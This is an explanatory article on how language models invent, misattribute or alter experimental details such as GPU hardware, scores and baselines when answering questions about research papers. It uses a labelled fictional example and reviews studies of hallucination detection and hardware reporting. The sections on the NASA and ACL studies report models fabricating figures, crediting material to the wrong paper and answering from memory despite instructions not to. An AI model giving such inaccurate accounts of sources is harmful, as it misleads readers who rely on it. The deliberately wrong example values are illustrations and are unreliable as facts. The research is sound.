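# How language models invent or misattribute hardware, numbers and baselines when answering questions about experiments

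## Experimental details and the ways an answer can get them wrong

Many people now ask large language models about published research instead of reading the paper. Some of their questions concern experimental details, which are the facts someone needs to repeat an experiment or compare it with another, such as the hardware, a setting, a score, or the method a score belongs to. The answer may include hardware or numbers that are not in the paper, or credit a result to the wrong method. Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, a term that also covers fabricated citations, false history and many other errors.

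A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the question and everything written so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Early choices therefore shape later ones. *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026), a paper on running several programs on one processor, describes how a tiny numerical difference can change which token ranks first when several continuations are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. A model may answer the same question with "four" one time and "eight" another.

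### A constructed example

The paper in this example is fictional, and so are its methods. Its authors present a method called Alder, which scores 71.3 per cent on a standard test. They compare it with two baselines, meaning existing methods that serve as points of comparison. Birch has 68.9, a figure they copied from the earlier paper that introduced Birch. Cedar has 66.0, which they obtained by running Cedar themselves. They name no hardware. Birch's authors did name theirs, in that earlier paper: four V100s. (The V100 and the newer A100 are GPUs, or graphics processing units, from the company Nvidia.)

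Someone now asks a language model three questions about the Alder paper.

| Kind of answer | Which GPUs did the authors use for Alder? | What did Alder score? | Which baseline came second, behind Alder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The authors do not name their hardware | 71.3 | Birch, at 68.9 |
| Invented value | Eight A100s | 76.4 | Dogwood, at 69.5 |
| Misattributed value | Four V100s (Birch's hardware) | 68.9 | Cedar, at 68.9 |
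| Altered value | None possible | 71.8 | Birch, at 69.8 |
| Abstention | Proper, and the same as the correct answer | Improper: the score is in the paper | Improper: the ranking is in the paper |

An invented value is one that appears nowhere in the source. A misattributed value is a real value from the source attached to the wrong method, dataset, metric, run or paper, such as Birch's score of 68.9 credited to another method. An altered value is close to one in the source but not the same, such as 71.8 instead of 71.3, or a slightly different threshold.

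The hardware column is uneven because the Alder paper reports no hardware for a model to alter. A model given only that paper also has no hardware to misattribute. The answer "four V100s" is therefore misattributed if the model was given both papers, but the same answer is invented if it was given only the Alder paper.

It can also be hard to tell an altered value from an invented one. If the source has 71.3, most people would take 71.8 for an altered version of it, but 76.4 could have come from anywhere. The rest of the sentence usually helps. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a system for checking claims against their sources, includes an example in which the claim has 500 participants from 12 countries and the source has 500 volunteers from 8. Although 12 is not very close to 8, the rest of the sentence matches, so the 12 clearly replaced the 8, and the system proposes changing it back.

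A number in an answer can be right even if it does not appear in the paper. The paper gives scores of 71.3 for Alder and 68.9 for Birch, so an answer can correctly say that Alder leads Birch by 2.4 points, though the paper never states the difference. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of machine-written news summaries, does not count information as hallucinated if a reader can infer it from the document, and the same rule makes sense here. An answer that puts the lead over Birch at 5.3 points would still be wrong, because that is the lead over Cedar.

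These errors have other names. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the source and extrinsic when it brings in material from outside. Misattributed values are therefore intrinsic, and invented values are extrinsic. Altered values don't fit neatly into either category, because the number is new but replaces one in the source. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with scientists who read answers about their own papers. Their categories are finer: made-up numerical data, false technical content, "reference confusion" (mixing up sources and their content) and "source confusion" (crediting information to the wrong paper). *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) points to several schemes that overlap but don't fully match.

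### What the hardware and the baselines tell a reader

A GPU is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers designed it for computer graphics, but the same ability suits the arithmetic of training AI models. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know which GPUs it used, how many and for how long, if only to learn whether they can afford it. In *The novelty exposed*, a review of technical reports on openly released language models, Türkoğlu (2026) treats the compute behind a result as an indication of what it would take to reproduce or match it. One of those reports, on a model called OLMoE, gives all three details: 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about ten days.

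NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, uses a checklist in its 2026 template to ask authors for the type of processor, memory and running time behind each experiment. It also asks whether the whole project took more compute than the experiments in the paper, for instance because early attempts failed. Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection, though, and papers often leave out the hardware.

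Hardware can also change the numbers an experiment produces. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 0.004 to 1.00, twice. Each sum rounds back to 1.00. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different GPUs add in different orders, so *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run that outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism, where one machine gives the same result every time, from reproducibility, where different hardware gives the same result down to the last bit. A laboratory can have determinism and still get slightly different results on another model of GPU.

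Baselines also matter because a score of 71.3 means little without a comparison. NeurIPS guidelines from 2022 count the baselines among a paper's main experimental results, along with the new method. The comparison must be fair too. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, recommends giving a baseline the same treatment as the method under study, ideally including as much attention to tuning.

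Authors control the conditions of a comparison if they rerun the baseline, as the Alder authors did with Cedar, but not if they copy its score. Türkoğlu points out that a difference may then come from the models, the evaluation procedures or both. Readers can allow for this only if they know the score was copied. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a technique for data in which one class is rare, traces one paper's baseline numbers to an earlier paper and also points out that unless authors state the reuse, nobody else can tell whether the conditions were identical.

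So the best answer to the third question names Birch, at 68.9, and adds that the authors copied this score from earlier work. Alder's 5.3-point lead over Cedar comes from one group's own runs, but its 2.4-point lead over Birch might grow or vanish if the authors reran Birch, which might also score below Cedar. A number's provenance is the record of which experiment, run or table cell it came from, and an answer can lose that record even when every digit is correct.

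### Answering from memory, answering from a source, and declining

The standard for a good answer depends on what information the model could use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factuality tests from Google, separately assesses answers that a model gives from its internal parameters, with a search tool, or from a document the tester supplies.

A model that answers from memory can draw only on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The text of the Alder paper is not in its input, and the parameters don't contain a copy it can look up. When someone supplies the paper, the input contains its text along with the question. With retrieval, software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives only those to the model, so the model may receive the sentence with Alder's score but not the table row for Cedar. Grounding means making an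 answer depend on a supplied source and checking it against that source.

Abstention means declining to give a value. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, counts "I don't know" and similar expressions as abstention, along with replies that point out a problem with the question. It does not count a direct answer without sufficient caveats, though "sufficient" is open to interpretation. "Probably eight A100s, though I can't be certain" is a guess with a caveat, and a reader who copies it into a spreadsheet may well leave out the "probably".

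"The authors do not name their hardware" is a claim about the paper and can be false, whereas "I don't know" describes only the model's state. A model answering from memory has no basis for the claim about the paper. A model given a few retrieved passages can report only that those passages mention no hardware. A model given the whole paper can make the stronger claim, which is correct for the GPU question. The same kind of answer to the question about Alder's score would be an error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also include this error in their scheme, where a system reports that information is unavailable when the paper plainly contains it.

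### Agreement with the source, and truth

So far "correct" has meant that the answer agrees with the paper. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, test this by asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, [statement]", where P is the source. They deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. An answer can agree with the paper and still be wrong about what happened in the laboratory, or be right about what happened and disagree with the paper.

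Suppose Alder's experiments did run on eight A100s, as the computer logs would show. The invented answer in the table is then true, but it still fails the "According to P" test. Suppose also that Alder swaps two digits when copying Birch's score, which Birch reports as 69.8. The answer "Birch, at 68.9" then agrees with Alder but is false about what Birch measured, while the altered value, 69.8, is true but disagrees with Alder.

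Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write two such standards as formulas. Here *R* is the reference text, *c* is any claim in the answer, and a value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \not\models c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \models \neg c \;\lor\; (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\text{true}(c))]$$

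Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if it makes even one claim that the reference does not support. Under the factual rule, it counts only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific, checkable statement that is untrue. The two rules give the same result for most answers but differ when an answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. The eight A100s are such a detail, so they count as a hallucination under the faithfulness rule but not under the factual rule.

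However, the factual rule gives the reference priority over conflicting sources, so it does not quite test whether an answer is true. Valjakka and colleagues wrote it for general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. If the Alder paper is the reference, the true figure of 69.8 contradicts it and counts as a hallucination under both rules. The false figure of 68.9 would probably not be counted under the factual rule, because the annotators consulted outside sources only when the reference was not enough to judge an answer.

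Whether an answer may add true details that its source doesn't give depends on the use. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in summaries. In one of their examples, a journalist's summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article doesn't give the year, and this does a newspaper reader no harm. For experimental details, the stricter standard of allowing only what the source supports is easier to defend. Anyone who reads that Alder trained on eight A100s will assume that the authors reported it, and if the number is a guess, they can't tell from the answer whether it is right. Someone repeating the experiment wants the true number, but if the paper doesn't give it, they have to get it from the authors, their code or their logs.

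### Why the errors are hard to notice

Every wrong value in the table has the right form. The question about GPUs gets a quantity and a product name, and the question about a score gets a percentage with one decimal place. The values are also plausible in size, so an accuracy of 71.8 per cent looks odd only to someone who remembers 71.3. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' definition of a hallucination covers information that appears plausible but is false or fabricated.

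Checking the answer means opening the paper, which the reader was often hoping to avoid. The amount of work depends on the error. A search of the text for 76.4 finds nothing, which is a useful warning, but a search for the legitimate 2.4 finds nothing either. A search for 68.9 succeeds, and a hasty checker will stop there without reading the row's label. Türkoğlu's own method has the same limit. Language models coded the technical reports and had to give a verbatim quotation for every value. A script then confirmed that each quotation was in the report, but it could not confirm that the model had read it correctly.

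The hardware answer takes the most work to refute, because the checker has to confirm that the paper names no GPUs anywhere. NeurIPS allows authors to put full experimental details in an appendix, in supplementary material or with the code, so reading the nine-page main paper may not be enough.

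## Answers about published papers, checked by scientists

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists question a language model about their own papers and judge the answers, since a wrong detail that most readers would miss may be obvious to the person who wrote the paper. This is similar to someone asking how a published experiment was done, although the experiments are mostly from aerospace engineering and the hardware is more often a microphone than a GPU.

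### Thirteen scientists and their own papers

Three of the scientists belonged to the research team and had 15 to 40 years of research experience. Two wrote questions and commented on the answers. One asked 28 questions about five papers on aeroacoustics (the study of noise from moving air), and the other asked 40 about four papers on testing materials without damaging them, for a total of 68 question-answer pairs. The third only helped to classify the errors.

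For each question, the system searched the papers for up to 60 relevant sentences and gave them to the model, each labelled with its paper and section, so the model did not have to rely on memory. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which an institution can run on its own computers. It was instructed not to invent or assume anything missing from the supplied text. The researchers also corrected the text of the papers by hand, so that they would not mistake PDF conversion errors for the model's errors.

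The team used the comments to identify 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures. Knowing the subject affected which errors people noticed. A specialist in language models labelled the same 68 answers, and the specialist and the experts shared only 20 of the 49 labels from this first round. For one answer about how a microphone array was tested, the specialist noted missing information, while the expert also noticed that the order of the tests was wrong.

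Ten more scientists, all recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then tried out the scheme. Each picked three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. In a two-hour session, they first read the answers and commented freely, then evaluated them with a checklist of more than thirty questions based on the scheme.

### Wrong numbers, false descriptions and mixed-up papers

Asked for specific test results, the system answered that a simulation differed from calculated wave speeds by less than 2 per cent and from the experiment by up to 16 per cent. The differences in the reference were 1 to 14 per cent. The 2 and the 16 look like altered values, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues class the answer as partly incorrect. They also report seeing performance figures and percentage differences with no support in the source, which they label separately as invented numerical data, but they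 print no example.

False technical content covers invented properties, limitations and capabilities, and any other made-up information about the paper's contents. Hardware that a paper never mentions would belong here. In the published example, the system was asked what a diffractive optic is and said that it changes light through processes such as "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction, as its name suggests, and not by any of the processes in the answer, though the answer would sound competent to anyone outside optics.

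The system also misidentified the sources of information. It attributed techniques from one paper to experiments in another and matched papers with the wrong years. Given four papers, it described "a central theme in all three papers" and then used material found only in the fourth. Within a single paper, it cited page 13 of a ten-page article and a Table 19 when there were only four tables.

The table shows how many of the ten later scientists reported each kind of error.

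| Kind of error | Unprompted | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong details in a broadly correct answer | 8 | 2 |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| False technical content | 3 | Not on the checklist |
| References matched with the wrong content | 4 | 0 |
| Information credited to the wrong paper | 3 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The table counts experts, so a scientist who found five invented numbers would add one to the total. It doesn't show how many of the 120 answers contained an error. The checklist column also seems to count only experts who found something further. All ten reported, unprompted, that the system had misinterpreted a paper, but none reported this with the checklist, which would be odd if they had started afresh.

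Invented numbers may be rare, or experts may miss them. These scientists did miss citation errors at first. Only one of the ten set out to check citations, and another noticed a problem because it was in the scientist's own name. When the checklist prompted them to check whether authors, years and titles were correct, eight found errors. It also included an equally direct question about numbers, and nobody reported an invented one. The scientists had also paid close attention to numerical details from the start, so there is little sign that they overlooked numbers as they had overlooked citations.

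A single report of an invented number doesn't show that such errors are rare. Eight of the ten experts reported wrong details unprompted, a category that could include wrong percentages. Few of the study's 188 questions were likely to elicit an invented figure, as 24 asked for technical details such as parameters or equipment and five asked for calculations. The study also had no independent answer key, so an error that a scientist missed twice went unrecorded. With only ten experts, one report is statistically compatible with anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent of such experts noticing an invented number.

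When the system failed on an experimental detail, it often left the detail out. It told one scientist that a paper did not explicitly state the type of microphone architecture, although the paper's purpose was to explain that architecture. It told another that a paper gave no specific numerical results, although a table on page 8 compared two designs. When asked how the team had characterised its microphones, it correctly listed four measurements but omitted the calibration settings and the equipment. The experts thought that this omission alone could mislead.

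The ten scientists sometimes asked questions that the supplied text could not answer, and the model then made the opposite mistake. Despite its instructions, it tried to answer from what it had learned in training. A model is in the same position when someone asks which GPUs an experiment used and the paper doesn't report them. However, Mixtral was more than two years old when the study came out, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to more powerful systems.

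### Small models asked about papers they could not see

Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) collected a much larger set of answers in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*. They started from 293 award-winning papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. For each of nine languages, annotators with a background in the field took 100 of these papers and wrote one question about each. One English question was about which taxonomy of outliers a paper uses.

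Sixteen openly available models answered the questions, most of them small, with seven to thirteen billion parameters. The English answers came from Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The models received the paper's title, its authors' names, the question and, in some cases, the abstract. They never saw the full paper, so they had to answer from memory about anything outside the abstract. The plan was to judge eight answers to each question, but after unusable output was removed, English had 588 answers, while French and Italian had 1,000 each. Whoever wrote a question also judged the answers to it.

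A follow-up paper makes it possible to work out how many answers were wrong. Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *SHROOM-CAP*, describe a competition to detect the errors in this collection, and they give the score of a detector that simply calls every answer wrong. The score is macro-F1. For each class of answer, wrong and right, F1 combines precision (how many of the answers placed in the class belong there) with recall (how many of the answers that belong there the detector found), and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, a detector that calls everything wrong has precision *w* and recall 1 for that class. It finds no right answers, so its F1 for them is zero. Its macro-F1, *m*, is therefore

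$$m = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2w}{1+w} = \frac{w}{1+w}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

For English, *m* is 0.467, which means that 88 per cent of the test answers were wrong.

| Language | Share of test answers judged wrong | Score for calling every answer wrong | Best score in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88% | 0.467 | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 67% | 0.401 | 0.76 |
| French | 84% | 0.456 | 0.86 |
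| Hindi | 91% | 0.476 | 0.84 |
| Italian | 33% | 0.250 | 0.87 |
| Bengali | 98% | 0.496 | 0.69 |
| Gujarati | 51% | 0.337 | 0.64 |
| Malayalam | 56% | 0.358 | 0.65 |
| Telugu | 53% | 0.347 | 0.72 |

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because the papers, questions, annotators and most of the models also changed with the language. Italian may have had easier questions or better models. Still, these models were wrong more often than right in eight of the nine languages, and in English they were wrong about seven times out of eight.

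The error rate varied with the type of question. Sinha and colleagues used another language model to sort the questions into types and compared the types on 877 labels. Questions about quantities had wrong answers in 92 of 121 cases, or 76 per cent. The rate was 71 per cent for "concept completion" questions, which ask for a missing who, what or which. It was only 35 per cent for questions that ask for confirmation of a fact, and 22 per cent for questions about the purpose of something. The overall association was statistically significant but modest. Only the two low rates differed significantly from what chance would produce, so quantities were not reliably worse than average. They don't explain how they got from more than 7,000 answers to 877 labels.

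"How many GPUs did the authors use?" asks for a quantity, and "Which GPUs?" asks for a missing item. Both types of question have high error rates. Confirmation questions have lower ones partly because they are easier to guess. A model that knows nothing will be right about half the time when it must answer yes or no, but it has little chance of guessing a particular number.

The papers behind wrong answers did not have significantly more or fewer citations than the papers behind right answers in any of the nine languages. A model may still know the main idea of a famous paper better. Every paper in the collection had won an award, so the comparison provides little evidence about obscure papers.

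### Why the detectors did no better than guessing

Sinha and colleagues also tested six existing hallucination detectors. The detectors' overall macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and most of the results were near or below random guessing. The paper counts only fluent false answers as hallucinations, which complicates the task because some of the false answers were also badly written. Leaving out the badly written answers raised the overall scores only slightly, to between 0.41 and 0.53.

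One likely reason is that the programs can process only one passage of a long paper at a time. The researchers therefore split each paper into passages, had the program compare the answer with each one, and kept the highest probability of a hallucination. If a program wrongly flags a correct answer 5 per cent of the time on any one passage, and the mistakes are independent, it will flag that answer 79 per cent of the time over 30 passages. The real problem is probably worse, because most passages have nothing to do with the question, and at least one of the programs counted an answer as hallucinated if the passage neither supported nor contradicted it.

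The researchers tested this explanation by giving the programs only the section that an annotator had marked as relevant. On the English answers, HDM-2's score rose by 0.12, another program's rose by 0.02, and a third's fell by 0.03. Long papers therefore explain only part of the failure.

SelfCheckGPT had a different weakness, because it doesn't use the paper. It has a model produce several answers and flags disagreement among them, so it can't detect a wrong guess that the model makes every time.

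The training material matters as well. *"AGI" Team at SHROOM-CAP* (Rathva, Mishra and Malviya, 2025) describes a competition entry trained on 124,821 examples, most of them general and most synthetic. It scored 0.85 on examples held back from this material, but only 0.31 to 0.51 on the competition's answers. In English it scored 0.42, less than it would have by calling every answer wrong. Rathva and colleagues suspect that the scientific content was unfamiliar and that the datasets defined hallucination differently. Their detector also received only the answer, not the question or any part of the paper. It might learn how false answers tend to sound, but it could not tell whether an experiment used four GPUs or eight.

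The winning competition entry in English, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with retrieval, scored 0.92. In the other eight languages, the top entry was a classifier tuned for the task, which received the question, the answer and the most relevant passages. Detection on these answers is therefore quite feasible, at least in the languages with plenty of training data. In Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu, for which the organisers released no training examples, the best scores were between 0.64 and 0.72.

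### Errors planted in peer reviews

Reviewers also make claims about experiments, for instance that a paper lacks a baseline or reports a certain gain. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 38,063 human-written reviews of 12,000 machine-learning papers and had a language model rewrite sentences in them to introduce errors of a chosen type. The advantage of this method is that the researchers know where each planted error is and what type it is meant to be, though the task isn't question answering.

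Two of the nine types concern numbers and attribution. A Number error is a number that differs from the original. An Attribution Failure is a claim credited to the wrong source or presented as fact without a citation. A score credited to the wrong method might also count as False Concatenation, the type for claims that wrongly combine information about several things.

Lin and colleagues report detection results only for all error types together. On single sentences from reviews of NeurIPS 2024 papers, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.71 for finding the false ones, and a model that the researchers trained on planted errors reached 0.91. On whole reviews, which were harder, GPT-5.2 flagged 89 per cent of those with a planted error but also roughly 70 per cent of those without one. Four specialised detectors, including the HHEM program that had done badly on the ACL papers, were close to random on whole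 reviews.

The results by type come from a different task, in which the model already knows that a sentence is false and has to name the type of error. These are the F1 scores for single sentences:

| Type of error | General models, prompted only | Models trained on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.55–0.73 | 0.85–0.91 |
| Attribution Failure | 0.13–0.23 | 0.60–0.77 |
| False Concatenation | 0.12–0.38 | 0.63–0.83 |

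The task doesn't test whether models catch wrong numbers and miss wrong attributions. If a sentence is known to be false and contains a number, "Number" is a good guess even without the paper. Attribution errors have no such marker, and a model might well detect that a sentence credits the wrong method but still choose another label, such as Entity. The scores do suggest that general models are poor at classifying the mistakes they find.

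Lin and colleagues also looked for errors that nobody had planted. Two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers and found 20 hallucinations. The model trained on planted errors flagged the reviews containing all 20, but it also flagged about 250 others, which is more than a dozen false alarms for every real error. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 of the 20 and raised a false alarm on 0.3 per cent of the remaining reviews. Judging by these few cases, a strong general model can be a useful checker when it has the paper to compare with.

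In a separate check of flagged sentences, the experts found that some false alarms came from reviewers repeating exaggerated claims from the papers themselves. The detector flagged the exaggerations as the reviewers' own.

### Authors as judges, and errors made to order

An author may check an answer against memory instead of the paper, and so accept an answer that correctly names the GPUs used in an experiment even if the paper doesn't name them. The NASA checklist allows this because its criterion is whether the numerical information in an answer is correct, not whether the paper contains it. Some invented values may therefore have gone uncounted because they happened to be right. Authors may also be stricter than other readers, since they know which point they most wanted to make and notice when an answer leaves it out.

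The annotators of the ACL papers had no such inside knowledge. But only one person judged each answer, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. Neither study tested ordinary readers, though if experienced scientists overlook false citations of their own field's literature until a checklist prompts them to look, newcomers seem unlikely to do better. The ten scientists were volunteers from one organisation, and they found the checklist tiring even for twelve questions.

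Planted errors have the opposite problem, because the right verdict is known but it is unclear how natural the mistakes are. Each is an edit to a single sentence, whereas Lin and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may involve more complicated failures of reasoning. About half the whole reviews in the detection test contained a planted error, while fewer than 2 per cent of the real reviews contained an error. At the lower rate, even a modest tendency to flag sound reviews produces mostly false alarms. Human reviewers wrote the real reviews, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a language model would get an experimental detail wrong.

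## Questions about hardware that papers often leave out

Papers often don't report which GPUs an experiment used, so a question about them may assume information that the paper doesn't contain. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for these details in 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models). Leading conferences had accepted about nine in ten of the papers. About a quarter named a type of GPU, and about a sixth gave the number of GPUs.

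The exact figures are inconsistent. In one sentence, 1,096 papers (16.8 per cent) list their GPU type and 1,608 (24.7 per cent) list storage, meaning the GPU's memory. Two sentences later, 16.51 per cent give the number of GPUs and 24.22 per cent give the type. Both pairs of percentages come from the same two counts, but the second pair is calculated from the 6,640 papers collected before the researchers removed 123 duplicates. The labels still conflict, because 1,096 is the number of papers with a GPU type in one sentence and with a GPU count in the other. The second set of labels is probably right, since authors who name a GPU often omit how many they had.

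*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found higher reporting rates in 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. An identifiable GPU model appeared in 49.6 per cent of the papers, and both the model and the number of GPUs appeared in 38.5 per cent. Over the period, the share with a GPU model rose from about 30 to 57 per cent, and the share with both details rose from about 15 to 49 per cent.

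Part of the difference between the surveys may be real. A paper on foundation models may only query a commercial model over the internet, so it has no GPUs of its own to report. The methods also differed. Hao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract the details, and their prompt gave it a list of GPU types that repeats the A100 and omits the newer H100. The published ranking has at least ten types, more than the list offers, so the model didn't always keep to the list. It may still have missed some hardware or put it in the wrong category.

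### A perfect reader that always answers

Suppose that 240 of 1,000 papers name a GPU, which is close to Hao and colleagues' figure, and that someone asks a language model which GPU was used in each paper. If the model never misreads a paper but always answers, it will give 240 correct answers and 760 unsupported ones. A test that used only the 240 papers that name a GPU would give the same model a perfect score.

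More generally, let *r* be the share of papers that report the detail and *a* the share of the remaining papers on which the model abstains. The number of unsupported answers per 1,000 questions is then

$$1000\,(1-r)(1-a).$$

In Chen and colleagues' survey, *r* is 0.57 for 2025, and a model that never abstains still gives 430 unsupported answers. In Hao and colleagues' collection, *r* for the number of GPUs is about 0.165, and the model gives 835. The model in the example already reads perfectly, so better reading wouldn't change these figures.

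The calculation assumes that people ask about a random sample of papers, which they don't. They may ask mostly about famous papers with long appendices. They may also ask a model because they Searched a paper for the hardware and found nothing, in which case almost every question would have no answer in the paper. Some of the unsupported answers would also happen to be true.

### A count that may be the wrong way round

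Hao and colleagues also checked how well GPT-4o mini, an older model from 2024, had extracted the details. They surveyed first authors about the hardware used in 312 papers, and two researchers searched the same papers by hand. According to the text, the researchers found a GPU count in 172 papers and the model found one in only 116, which would mean the model missed about a third of the counts.

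172 and 116 add up to 288, the number of papers whose authors reported a count in the survey. The other details follow a similar pattern.

| Detail | Papers whose authors reported it in the survey | Papers that contain it, according to the text | Second number as a share of the first | Missing rate in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 288 | 172 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Type of GPU | 292 | 141 | 48.3% | 48.3% |
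| GPU hours | 281 | 249 | 88.6% | 88.6% |

So 172, 141 and 249 look like counts of papers that lack the detail. The GPU hours row is the strongest evidence, because only about 13 per cent of the full collection reported even an inference time (how long the model took to run), so it would be odd for 249 of these 312 papers to give their GPU hours.

On this reading, the check no longer shows how many GPU counts the model overlooked, because 172 may be the number of papers with no GPU count to find. However, Hao and colleagues later compare the paper's count with the author's count for 140 papers, which doesn't fit this reading because it is more than 116. They don't explain where the extra papers came from, and the appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

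Suppose someone asks a language model how many of the 312 papers contained a GPU count. The answer "172" is probably false, but it matches the source sentence, so anyone who checks it there will accept it. "116" is probably closer to the truth, but a checker could reasonably mark it as misattributed, since the text gives 116 as the model's result. The best answer would give 172 and add that the paper's own percentages contradict it.

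### When the authors remember a different number

Even a clearly reported GPU count may differ from the number used. In the comparison of 140 papers, 65 first authors (46.4 per cent) said they had used more GPUs than their paper stated, and 21 (15 per cent) said they had used fewer. The numbers matched for the other 54 papers.

Some authors explained that they had run experiments that didn't make it into the final paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one that handled the largest set of experiments. The published numbers can still be correct, because a paper may give the hardware for its main experiment while the whole project used more. The survey asked for the "number of GPUs that I used in this paper", which an author could take to mean the main experiment or the whole project. Some mismatches may also come from faulty memories or from errors in extracting the published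 count.

An answer can allow for this by saying "the paper reports four GPUs", which is correct as long as the model has read the paper correctly. Saying "the project used four GPUs" would have been wrong for many of these papers, by their authors' accounts. The distinction is especially important when estimating the cost of repeating a whole project, since three times as many authors remembered using more GPUs than their paper reported as remembered using fewer.

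### Quote the hardware or answer "no"

A prompt can present "the paper doesn't say" as an ordinary answer. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used such a prompt in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* to survey 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of each paper and a series of questions about what its authors had documented.

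The hardware prompt asks whether a paper provides specific hardware details. A specific GPU or processor counts as a "yes", as does a cloud machine with its specifications. Phrases such as "on a GPU" or "on a server" are too vague, and hardware that had no part in the experiments doesn't count either. The model returns a 1 or a 0 and quotes the passage that supports its decision or, if the answer is "no", briefly explains why the information is insufficient.

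To test the method, the researchers labelled 160 randomly chosen papers by hand. On hardware, the model's accuracy was 97.5 per cent, its precision 94.7 per cent and its recall 98.2 per cent. These figures imply that the model correctly answered "yes" for 54 of the 55 papers that gave hardware details, and wrongly answered "yes" for three of the 105 that did not.

Those 105 papers are the closest these studies come to testing a model on missing hardware details. The model wrongly answered "yes" for three of them, or just under 3 per cent, although with so few papers the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent. It did somewhat worse on the 400 older papers that the researchers had used to develop the prompt, with an accuracy of 93.7 per cent. The published scores for those papers imply about 20 false "yes" answers among some 310 without hardware details, or roughly 6 per cent.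 If a model gave unsupported answers at these rates in the 1,000-paper example, it would give about 20 to 50 of them instead of 760.

This comparison is rough because deciding whether a paper names any hardware is easier than naming it. A question such as "Which GPUs did the authors use?" also implies that the paper names them, while Coakley and colleagues' prompt presents it as normal for a paper to name hardware or not. They didn't test the same model without the examples or the required quotation, so it is unclear how much each part of the prompt helped.

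The quotation does make errors easier to catch. In one false "yes", the model cited a sentence saying the work had benefited from "computing resources from CALMIP under grant P21001". CALMIP is a French supercomputing centre, and the sentence names no processor, GPU or amount of memory. Readers can see that the quotation doesn't support the answer, whereas with only a "yes" they would have had to open the paper to check.

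A "no" from this method applies only to the text the model received. The researchers left out figures and separate supplementary files, where authors sometimes list their hardware. They also note that the models they evaluated had almost certainly seen these papers in training, so some correct answers may have come from memory.

Across the five conferences, the share of papers reporting their hardware grew by about half a percentage point a year up to 2018 and by 7.6 points a year from 2019, when NeurIPS introduced its checklist. The growth rate changed most at NeurIPS, from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. On the fitted line, the NeurIPS share rose almost 60 points between 2019 and 2024, so a question about hardware is much more likely to have an answer in a recent NeurIPS paper than in one from 2018.

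The checklist may have caused this, but the evidence is mixed. Of seven kinds of documentation, only hardware improved faster at every conference after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. For all seven together, the researchers found no sign that checklists had sped up improvement. Authors can also choose where to submit, and those who document their work carefully may prefer a conference that asks for it.

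### Naming the GPU and counting it

Chen and colleagues needed the actual hardware, so they prompted the model for names and counts. They told it to extract only hardware the authors had used in their own experiments, to leave the count empty if the authors hadn't stated it, and to return an empty list if there was no such hardware. They also included examples of likely confusions. In one, a sentence contrasts an earlier team's 64 V100s with the authors' own 8 A100s, and the correct output contains only the A100s. In the constructed example, the same confusion would credit Alder with Birch's four V100s. The researchers also removed each paper's introduction and related-work section, where authors tend to describe other people's experiments.

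They tested four models on 400 papers that people had annotated. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Model | Correct GPU name | Correct name and count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.874 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.932 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.933 | 0.879 |

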